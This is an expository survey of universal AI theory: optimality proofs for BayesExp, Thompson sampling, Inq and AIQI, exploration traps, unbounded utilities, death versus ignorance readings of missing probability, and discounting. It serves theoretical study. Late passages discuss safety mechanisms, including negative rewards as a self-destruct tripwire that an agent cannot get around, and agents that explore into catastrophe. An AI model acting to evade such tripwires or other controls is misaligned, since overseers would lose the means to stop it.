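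Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs. The agent acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. If the agent gets less reward than it expected from the drawn environment, it learns from the shortfall. The true environment keeps a positive probability of being drawn, so the agent keeps testing the optimal policy. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives the first proof that this method works in such a broad setting.

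The third agent is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq considers informative expeditions of every length. At each step it takes the next action of an $m$-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Because it decides again at every step, it may abandon an expedition partway through.

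| Agent | What tends to zero | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Average gap over time, with probability 1 (weak optimality) | Doesn't shrink, and grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Expected gap (optimality in mean) | None |
| Inq | The gap itself, with probability 1 (strong optimality) | Bounded |

Inq can be strongly optimal because it never commits to an exploratory expedition. Thompson sampling does commit, and Leike shows that this prevents it from being strongly optimal. In his example, the agent keeps starting two-step tests. After the first step, it would do better to turn back, but it continues because it is still following the policy for the environment it sampled. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often.

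All three guarantees require a grain of truth, which means the prior gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. They don't require universal weights or a preference for short programs, and they also hold for a dogmatic prior. In the earlier example, the threatening environment had a weight of 0.909, so about one Thompson draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture. Once such a draw makes the agent disobey and the agent earns any reward, that reward refutes the threat.

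The prior still affects how long learning takes, and none of these theorems bounds that time. Leike considers concrete rates impossible in such a broad class. Exploration can also be wasteful when the prior is sensible. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.999, another gives 1 and 99 others give nothing, and the agent knows only which one gives 0.999. By Leike's calculation, a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stays with that lever and loses 0.1 over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and loses about 50.

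### An agent without a world model

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all use beliefs about environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent without such beliefs. AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect after each possible action, without predicting what it will observe on the way.

The quantity it predicts is a return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels:

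$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\qquad z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}.$$

AIQI starts with a class of return predictors, each of which gives a probability for every level of $z_t$ after any history and action. It mixes them by Bayes' rule, as AIXI mixes environments. At each step, it computes the average predicted return $\hat Q(h_{<t},a)$ for every action $a$. With probability $\tau$ it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest average.

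AIQI gradually improves its whole policy without planning ahead, by choosing the best next action at every step. This works because its predictions cover its own future behaviour, including the improvements it will make.

The return at step $t$ depends on rewards up to step $t+H-1$, so an agent that learns from returns can't insert each one after its action in the history until those rewards arrive. Kim and Lee therefore use $N$ separate predictors, with $N\ge H$, and insert returns into each predictor's copy of the history only at every $N$th step.

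Suppose $H=3$ and $N=4$. The predictor for step 13 has a history with returns inserted at steps 1, 5 and 9. The return at step 9 covers the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, which the agent has seen by step 13. At step 14, the agent uses a different predictor, whose history has returns inserted at steps 2, 6 and 10. Every return would also be available in time with $N=3$. The proof uses the extra step to consider what a predictor would forecast after one more hypothetical action.

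### The optimality theorem

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that with probability 1 its gap eventually stays below any level above $\varepsilon$. We can make the tolerance $\varepsilon$ as small as we like, but we have to fix it in advance. The table lists the theorem's conditions, with the values they require for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Parameter | Condition | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
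|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Return length $H$ | leaves at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the discount weight | 66 | 917 |
| Period $N$ | at least $H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | 104 | 1,307 |

The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This is circular because that distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles can satisfy the condition.

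The proof starts from the fact that the mixture dominates the true return predictor. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the mixture's forecasts therefore become accurate on the histories that AIQI produces. The argument for AIXI ended at this point, because accurate forecasts about its own behaviour gave no information about other actions. AIQI, however, takes every action with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, so every sequence of $k$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^k$. A large error about any short alternative sequence of actions would therefore appear as an error in the forecasts about AIQI's own behaviour.

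The rest of the proof turns good single choices into a good policy. Let $\delta_1$ be the value AIQI loses by not taking the best next action, assuming that it follows its usual policy afterwards. The full gap $\Delta_t$ is at most $\delta_1$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap one step later. Applying this inequality $L=N-H+1$ times gives

$$\Delta_t\;\le\;\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\bar\delta_1(t+l),$$

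where $\bar\delta_1(t+l)$ is the average one-step loss after $l$ hypothetical steps. The parameters divide $\varepsilon$ into fifths. One fifth covers everything beyond the $L$ steps, and one each covers rounding, cutting off the returns after $H$ steps, and random actions. The last fifth is for prediction errors, which shrink with time.

The forecast errors may have to shrink a great deal. With two actions and the parameters for $\gamma=0.9$, the proof involves sequences of up to 39 actions, and a particular sequence may have a probability of only about $10^{-129}$. The guarantee begins only once forecasts are accurate to roughly that level. AIQI may do well much earlier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

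### Learning from someone else's history

AIQI isn't self-optimizing. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, the task consists of short episodes, each ending with a reward. In a two-step version, playing action 1 twice earns 1, playing it once and then switching earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. The history comes from a player who, after starting with action 1, repeats it only 15 per cent of the time. Starting with action 1 earns this player 0.15 on average, so AIQI learns to start with another action, expecting 0.3, even though always playing action 1 would earn 1.

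An agent with a model of the environment could learn the rule from the same history, because the player sometimes plays action 1 twice. AIQI instead learns how well each first move worked for this player. If AIQI then took control permanently, and its class contained the truth about its own returns, exploration would eventually correct the mistake. But a teacher can't correct it just by giving it a history, the method Wyeth proposed for AIXI. Without a world model, the agent depends more on its own experience.

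### How AIQI performed

Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context tree weighting. This method efficiently mixes many models that look at only a limited number of past symbols. They compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW, an older approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to model the environment and plans by simulating possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4×4 grid. With eight runs per task and limited computation, AIQI-CTW did better on all three, mainly because it spends no time on planning.

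The comparison measures reward against computing time. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps per task and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, so the results are not evidence that AIQI learns from less experience. Kim and Lee also reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations on the grid, and note that it can play optimally with far more computation. The experiments don't test the theorem either, because Kim and Lee set $N=H$, without the buffer the proof needs, and used only nine return levels in two of the tasks. With nine levels, the smallest $\varepsilon$ the theorem allows is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing when values lie between 0 and 1.

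### Repairing Self-AIXI

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI has one model of the environment and another of its own actions. It estimates the value of each action by assuming that it will then act as the second model predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This avoids AIXI's search through all possible plans. The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on strong extra assumptions, which Wyeth criticized as unjustified.

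Kim and Lee replace those assumptions with random exploration. Their agent takes a random action with probability $\tau$ and otherwise acts as before. If both models have a grain of truth, their combined forecasts become accurate on the agent's own histories. Random actions then extend this accuracy to short alternative plans, and the rest of the AIQI proof works almost unchanged. Because the agent never stops taking random actions, it is only $\varepsilon$-optimal, with $\varepsilon$ depending on $\tau$.

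The same argument thus works with or without an explicit world model, as AIQI shows. Both versions need exploration and a grain of truth, but not universal weights. AIQI's grain of truth is harder to obtain than AIXI's, because AIXI only needs the world to be in its class, whereas AIQI needs a correct account of how its own future behaviour will turn out in that world.

### Falling into a trap counts as optimal

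Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. In the heaven-and-hell world, an agent that has chosen hell gets 0 forever, but no policy could do better from there, so the gap between the agent and the best policy is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this weakness and regard it as unavoidable for learning agents in worlds with irreversible mistakes.

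Regret is a stricter measure: the total reward an agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Leike proves that the average regret per step of an agent that is optimal in mean tends to zero if the discount is well-behaved and the world is recoverable. In a recoverable world, unlike a heaven-and-hell world, an agent that has acted badly until step $t$ can still switch to the best policy and regain almost all of its value when $t$ is large.

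Exploration also makes an agent more likely to fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, a strongly optimal agent eventually causes every event that stays within its reach. An event stays within reach if the agent keeps encountering a recognizable situation in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent must eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, which is the paper's term for losing the ability to destroy itself. The theorem assumes the true world has no heaven, meaning the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.

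To see why, suppose the agent has tried a plan 50 times and then gives it up forever. In another computable world, everything is the same so far, but the 51st try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule out that world from its experience, and a strongly optimal agent has to do well there too, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies after every later try. If each try carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent.

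A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents in situations that recur with a positive frequency. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even in worlds that have a heaven. AIQI meets only the $\varepsilon$ version of strong optimality, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but its random actions have the same effect. Suppose one of two buttons is always fatal. With $\tau=0.001$, AIQI randomly presses the fatal one with probability 0.0005 per step, so its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1 per cent.

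The danger comes from requiring an agent to do well in every environment in a very broad class. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, where it is false. Given this risk, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, which supports Wyeth's defence of it. For example, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height, and sensibly never tested it.

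One alternative to asymptotically optimal agents is Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually maximizes expected reward under its beliefs, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If its horizon is bounded and both the true world and the mentor's policy have positive prior weight, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. In a simple test world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents tested.

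Mentee is not guaranteed to be optimal, since it may never discover something better that the mentor wouldn't try. It also still depends on its prior. When Mentee acts for itself, it takes the action its beliefs favour, so if its prior gives a large weight to a world that rewards destroying the sun, it could attempt this even if the mentor never would.

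## What must be true of the agent's utility function?

Every agent so far, including Mentee, pursues a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1. To give a universal agent another goal, we can replace this sum with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete course of events. Four properties of that function matter:

- A bounded utility stays between two fixed numbers.
- A continuous utility depends less and less on later events. What happens after step $n$ can change it only by an amount that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.
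- A program can approximate a lower semicomputable utility from below by reading more and more of the history.
- A history-based utility depends only on the agent's actions and percepts, and ignores anything that the agent doesn't observe.

The usual sum of rewards has all four properties, but other utilities can lack any of them.

| Utility | Bounded | Continuous | Lower semicomputable | History-based |
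|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes | no | no | yes | yes |
| $1-1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, zero for never pressing it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Discounted rewards, counting step $n$ only if the $n$th program runs forever | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1 if a lamp that the agent can't see is lit at step 100, otherwise zero | yes | yes | yes | no |

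A bounded utility function guarantees that expected utilities exist, and a continuous one guarantees that at least one policy is best. Lower semicomputability can let a program approximate the expected utilities from below. Most theorems about AIXI also assume a history-based utility.

### Payoffs that outgrow their improbability

Expected utility in these models is a weighted sum over infinitely many hypotheses, and it always converges if the utility function is bounded. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a computable utility function must be bounded for the sum to converge. In his model, the agent submits a number to an unknown computable function and assigns a utility to the output. He extended the result to agents that act and perceive repeatedly, as AIXI does, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal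 AI* (2009).

The sum diverges because a short program can produce an enormous payoff. Writing down a number $m$ takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, which divides the program's weight by roughly $m$. The program can then calculate $2^m$ and deliver that much utility. Suppose the rest of the program, including a record of everything the agent has seen, takes a million bits. If $m$ is two million, the payoff is $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$, and the program still adds more than $2^{999{,}900}$ to the expected utility after the penalty for length. Larger values of $m$ add even more. Past observations can't rule these programs out, because each program reproduces them.

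De Blanc's proof holds even if the prior penalizes long programs more steeply, as long as the penalty is computable. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before halting. This function exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, some program could compute an upper bound on $B$ at its own place in the list and print a larger number, contradicting the bound.

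For each $n$, de Blanc turns the program that prints $B(n)$ into an environment that repeats the agent's history so far, then searches for percepts worth at least $B(n)$ and delivers them. The search succeeds if the utility is computably unbounded, meaning that for any target, a program can find a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility. The weight of the $n$th environment is always greater than $f(n)$, for some positive computable function $f$. Since $B(n)$ is larger than $1/f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$, infinitely many terms of the sum are at least 1.

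Under the theorem, if the utility function is computably unbounded only from above, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

AIXI is partly protected because its set of percepts is finite, which makes every continuous utility function over histories bounded. If such a utility were unbounded, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would leave it unbounded, then at least one of the possible second steps, and so on. Along the resulting infinite history, later events could always change the utility by any amount, so it would not be continuous. A computable utility, which a program can approximate from both above and below, is continuous, so with finite percepts it is also bounded.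 De Blanc's result about such utilities therefore requires infinitely many possible percepts, such as the natural numbers. His broader theorem still applies with finite percepts to utilities such as the number of 1s before the first 0, which a program can approximate only from below.

### Ways out

De Blanc suggests bounding the utility function as the simplest way to make the expected-utility sum converge. An agent with bounded utility may still favor plans that are very unlikely to succeed. If utility is the number of happy lives up to a cap of $10^{30}$, a plan with a $10^{-20}$ chance of reaching the cap has an expected utility of $10^{10}$, so the agent prefers it to a plan that is certain to create a million happy lives.

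Another option is to use a smaller hypothesis class, which would exclude some computable worlds. An uncomputable utility may also fall outside the theorem. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's percepts, which is unbounded but, he says, has a finite expected value. The expected value is finite for some priors, such as one that gives the $n$th program the weight $2^{-n}$, but it is infinite with the usual weights $2^{-K}$. The complexity of a number $n$ is at most about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$, so environments that display $n$ contribute at least $1/(n\log_2 n)$ each, up to a constant factor, and the sum of these contributions is infinite.

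### Caring about the world itself

De Blanc considers the history-based utility perhaps the most questionable assumption in his proof. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. An alternative comes from Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, which defines utility on the program that runs the world. In the AIXI equation, the total reward depends only on percepts, so one can move it inside the sum over programs and replace it with a utility $u(q,a_{1:m})$ of the program and the actions:

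$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The agent can now care about an unseen lamp and gains nothing by faking observations, but it may never find out how to get what it wants. Suppose a switch turns the lamp on in world A and off in world B, and the two worlds produce identical percepts. No experience can change their relative odds, so the choice of universal machine permanently determines what the agent does with the switch. A history-based utility avoids this problem because it gives both worlds the same value.

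Mennen assumes a bounded utility function. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* explains why a bound is still needed when utility is defined on the world. Suppose utility grows in proportion to the number of happy lives in the world. A program can store the agent's observations so far, compute a gigantic number $f(m)$ from a short number $m$, and simulate a happy life $f(m)$ times. As $m$ increases, the program's weight falls roughly as $1/m$, while the utility grows as $f(m)$.

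The draft mentions a leverage penalty as a possible reply. If a world contains $N$ lives, an agent might give itself only a $1/N$ chance of being the one whose decision affects them all, which would cancel the large payoff. This requires all those lives to belong to agents who could have been in that position, but a hypothesis could instead contain vast numbers of beings that matter morally but aren't agents. Dividing each program's weight by its total running time would also remove the divergence in this example, because a program can't simulate more lives than it takes steps.

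### When waiting is always better

Even with a bounded utility function, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent gets a single undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that never presses earns nothing.

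Mennen had described a similar case. In it, an agent that always keeps the highest possible utility within reach waits at every step, because a utility close to 1 is still available, and ends up with a utility of 0.

The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because that history is worth 0 but the agent can still get nearly 1 after any finite wait. Discounting makes the utility continuous. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best time to press is step 4, for a discounted reward of 0.49. For discontinuous utilities, Mennen suggests choosing a small tolerance at the start, picking a policy within that tolerance of the highest possible utility, and following it forever. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent could plan to press at step 101.

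If the utility is continuous and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a best policy always exists. The proof starts with a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the highest possible value. As Leike points out, deterministic policies can behave in only finitely many ways over the first $n$ steps. Infinitely many policies in the sequence must therefore share the same first action. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to every possible first percept, and the same holds at each later step. Together, these shared choices define a limiting policy. By continuity, its value equals the limit of the values in the sequence, so no policy can do better. This argument doesn't require a computable utility. The best policy need not be unique, as *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demo of such agents, notes for the usual sum of rewards.

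Wyeth and Hutter use this kind of argument to extend AIXI to any continuous, nonnegative utility of the history. Their agent uses the same universal mixture as AIXI and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Its percepts need not include rewards. For example, it could be one of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprising observations.

### Missing probability as death

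The universal mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, so the agent may also need a utility for histories that end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, which means that no further percept arrives and the agent never acts again. The paper proves that every policy has the same value as it would if the agent, instead of dying, entered a state with reward 0 forever. The agent therefore values death at 0, even if it has no explicit representation of death.

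Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\times1=1 .$$

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so this policy is worth

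$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\times2^{-t}\times2=\tfrac23 .$$

An agent that knows this environment therefore acts safely, but one that has to learn about it may not, because surviving changes its beliefs. Every dangerous hypothesis has a safe counterpart, with the same predictions rescaled so that a percept always arrives. Martin and colleagues proved that the odds of the dangerous hypothesis against its safe counterpart never rise while the agent is alive.

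Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the perilous environment and 0.1 to its twin. Always taking action 2 has an expected value of $0.9\times\tfrac23+0.1\times2=0.8$, so the agent prefers action 1. If someone makes it take action 2 four times and it survives, the odds of the perilous environment to its twin fall from 9:1 to 9:16. The expected value of always taking action 2 rises to 1.52, and the agent switches to it.

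This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, but only death could raise the odds of the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true risk does not. An agent that sticks to action 1 can still believe forever that action 2 would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

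Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop producing output simply because it is a defective predictor. They therefore propose treating this missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability over the possible continuations and judges each policy by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility.

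The Choquet integral calculates this worst case. For ordinary probabilities, the expected value of a nonnegative quantity $f$ is the area under a curve that gives, for each level $b$, the probability that $f$ is at least $b$. The Choquet integral applies the same formula to a semimeasure $\nu$:

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db .$$

A history that breaks off counts towards level $b$ only if every possible continuation would reach $b$.

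In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1 per step. When the agent always takes action 2, the worst case gives it a reward of 2 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$ and a reward of 1 otherwise. The policy is now worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\big(2\times2^{-t}+1\times(1-2^{-t})\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}(1+2^{-t})=\tfrac43 .$$

The Choquet integral gives the same answer by summing over levels of utility. Every possible history is worth at least 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1. The agent is sure of at least 1.5 only if the first reward of 2 arrives, which has probability 1/2, and sure of at least 1.75 only if the second arrives too, which has probability 1/4. The levels above 1 therefore contribute $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac14+\cdots=\tfrac13$, for a total of $\tfrac43$. The safe policy is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers the risky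 one.

Other ways of treating the missing probability change the value again. Solomonoff's normalization rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the risky policy a value of 2. The iterative value that Leike and Hutter examined counts only histories that never end, and gives the same policy a value of 0. The agent's beliefs and rewards are the same in all these cases.

For standard AIXI, the death and ignorance readings give the same result. When rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, as does death. The readings conflict in the perilous environment because its lowest reward is 1.

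Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls their result one line of evidence that may support this pessimism. He also doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### When can a program approximate the value?

The choice between death and ignorance also affects computability. Wyeth and Hutter consider nonnegative, continuous, lower semicomputable utility functions on infinite histories. With such a utility function and a lower semicomputable environment, the highest Choquet value any policy can achieve is also lower semicomputable.

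The proof builds the value from finite histories. A program can approximate from below both the probability of a finite history and the lowest utility that history guarantees. Neither number is negative, so the total can only rise, as with the recursive value. The program approximates the best achievable value by working on all deterministic policies in parallel and keeping the highest value found so far.

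Under the death reading, a program may be unable to approximate the value from below if rewards are negative, because its estimate falls as it finds more probability for histories with negative rewards. If all rewards are negative or zero, it can typically approximate the value from above but not from below. The Choquet value of a bounded utility doesn't have this problem. Adding a constant to the utility adds the same constant to the value, so we can add a constant that makes the utility nonnegative, approximate the value, and then subtract the constant.

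The practical gain from Wyeth and Hutter's theorem is modest. Near-optimal versions of standard AIXI were already limit computable, and the theorem doesn't directly improve on that. The theorem may help prove that AIXItl approaches the best possible value as its time and length limits grow, but this depends on the strength of AIXItl's proof system.

### The sign of the rewards

Leike notes that adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference to an agent's choices when the environment's probabilities add up to 1. When they add up to less than 1, the constant can change the agent's choices, because the value of death stays at 0 while the values of all other outcomes shift. The table shows what happens in the perilous environment.

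| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2, death reading | Always action 2, ignorance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

Under the ignorance reading, the risky policy is always ahead by 1/3. Under the death reading, it is behind by 1/3 in the first row but ahead by 1/3 in the second and by 1 in the third.

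Martin and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for an agent that knows its environment and assigns death a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

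Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't need an explicit rule that a clever agent might get around. They warn that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that it would be difficult to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

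The mechanism also depends on treating missing probability as death with a value of 0. If the designers' model includes an explicit death state, the reward they assign to that state determines whether the agent seeks it. Under the pessimistic ignorance reading, an action that certainly ends the interaction counts as leading to the worst possible future, whatever the sign of the rewards, so even an agent with only negative rewards would avoid it whenever it had a better one.

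## How much depends on an infinite horizon?

AIXI doesn't require a finite horizon, although Hutter's one-line equation adds up rewards until a last step $m$. Leike and Hutter define the agent both for a fixed lifetime and for an endless discounted future. Given AIXI's other assumptions, a best policy exists for any discount whose weights have a finite sum. Under the recursive definition of value, Leike and Hutter's bounds on how hard AIXI is to compute are the same for both kinds of horizon.

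### How far ahead the agent looks

With geometric discounting, the share of the discount weight that lies more than $H$ steps ahead is $\gamma^H$. The effective horizon at a tolerance of one per cent is therefore the smallest whole number $H$ with

$$\gamma^H\le0.01,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad H\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln\gamma}.$$

With geometric discounting, the share of the remaining weight beyond the next $H$ steps is $\gamma^H$, which first falls below one per cent at 459 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 4,603 for $\gamma=0.999$. With the quadratic weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the total weight from step $k$ onwards is $1/k$, so the share beyond the next $H$ steps is $k/(k+H)$, which falls to one per cent at $H=99k$.

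| Discount weights | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for a lifetime of 1,000,000 steps | 989,902 | 980,101 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 459 | 459 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.999$ | 4,603 | 4,603 |
| Quadratic, $1/(k(k+1))$ | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| Nearly harmonic, $1/(k\ln^2k)$ | about $10^{200}$ | about $10^{400}$ |

Any fixed horizon is too short for some task; five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, favours a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance. He adds that people of age $k$ seem to plan for no more than about the next $k$ years.

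Without discounting, the total reward may be infinite, and there may be no best policy, as in the example of the agent that always gains by waiting. Legg and Hutter avoided this by considering only environments with a limited total reward, which replaces an assumption about the agent's patience with an assumption about the world.

Another option is to judge the agent by its average reward. Hutter proved that if the average reward and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same number, whatever the discount. But one may converge without the other. Suppose the rewards are a single 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average approaches 1/2. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s, so it never converges. With quadratic weights, the discounted value approaches 1/2 because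 the horizon grows faster than the runs.

### Replacing AIXI with a table

An infinite discounted horizon is close to a finite one. If two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, they earn the same expected rewards during those steps, so their values at the start can differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$, the share of the total discount weight that falls after step $k$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=459$, the difference is less than 0.01 in every environment.

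Leike and Hutter use this fact to describe a lookup table whose intelligence score is within 0.01 of AIXI's. The table lists AIXI's action after every possible history of fewer than 459 steps, and the agent can do anything afterwards. Because the table is finite, a program can store it, even though AIXI is uncomputable. But nobody could build it, because it would have about $10^{138}$ entries with only two possible percepts, and filling them in would require AIXI's own calculations. The result mainly shows a limit of the score, which is almost unaffected by anything an agent does after step 459.

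The same argument applies to a fixed lifetime $m$, for which the best policy is a finite table and therefore computable. To say anything useful about computability, Leike and Hutter had to consider the function that takes $m$ as input and returns the policy.

Eventual optimality is harder to achieve with a table. Theorems about it use the value from each step onward, divided by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$, so an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ still looks 459 steps ahead at step 1,000,000. A table that ends at step 459 therefore isn't eventually optimal. These theorems describe behavior as time goes to infinity, so they don't apply to an agent with a fixed lifetime.

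### Keeping to a plan

The choice of discount also determines whether an agent carries out its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, allow an agent to use a different list of weights at every step. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to a reward at step $t$. The agent's discounting is time consistent if, in every environment, the plans that are best under its weights at one step are also best under its weights at any other. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when there are positive numbers $\alpha_k$ such that

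$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k .$$

The ratio between the weights of any two future steps must therefore stay the same as the agent ages. This is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. It is necessary because, if the ratio between two future steps changed, we could offer the agent a choice between a reward at the earlier step and a reward at the later one, sized so that the agent prefers one under the old weights and the other under the new weights.

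A fixed lifetime, geometric discounting and power discounting (weights $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$) all meet the condition. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is from the present. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulation study of agents that know their environment, describes power discounting as effective because it combines consistency with a growing horizon.

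Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, is inconsistent over time. Suppose a reward $n$ days away has the weight $1/(1+0.2n)$. A person then prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$91.70 to them now. But \$110 in 31 days is worth \$15.30 to them now, and \$100 in 30 days is worth \$14.30, so they plan to wait for the \$110. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the \$100.

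An agent with time-inconsistent preferences can end up with no reward at all. Suppose it can collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later steps, plans to wait one step and then collect. It makes the same plan at every step, so it never collects the reward. An agent with geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.9$ collects 3/4 at step 3. Game-playing programs often use a moving window of this kind, apparently without much trouble, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that few games have rewards that grow with delay in this way.

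An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this game always has an equilibrium, a policy that none of these selves would want to change on its own. The waiting example has two equilibria. In one, the agent collects at odd steps, so it gets 1/2 immediately. In the other, it collects at even steps, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. The equilibrium condition alone doesn't determine which policy to follow.

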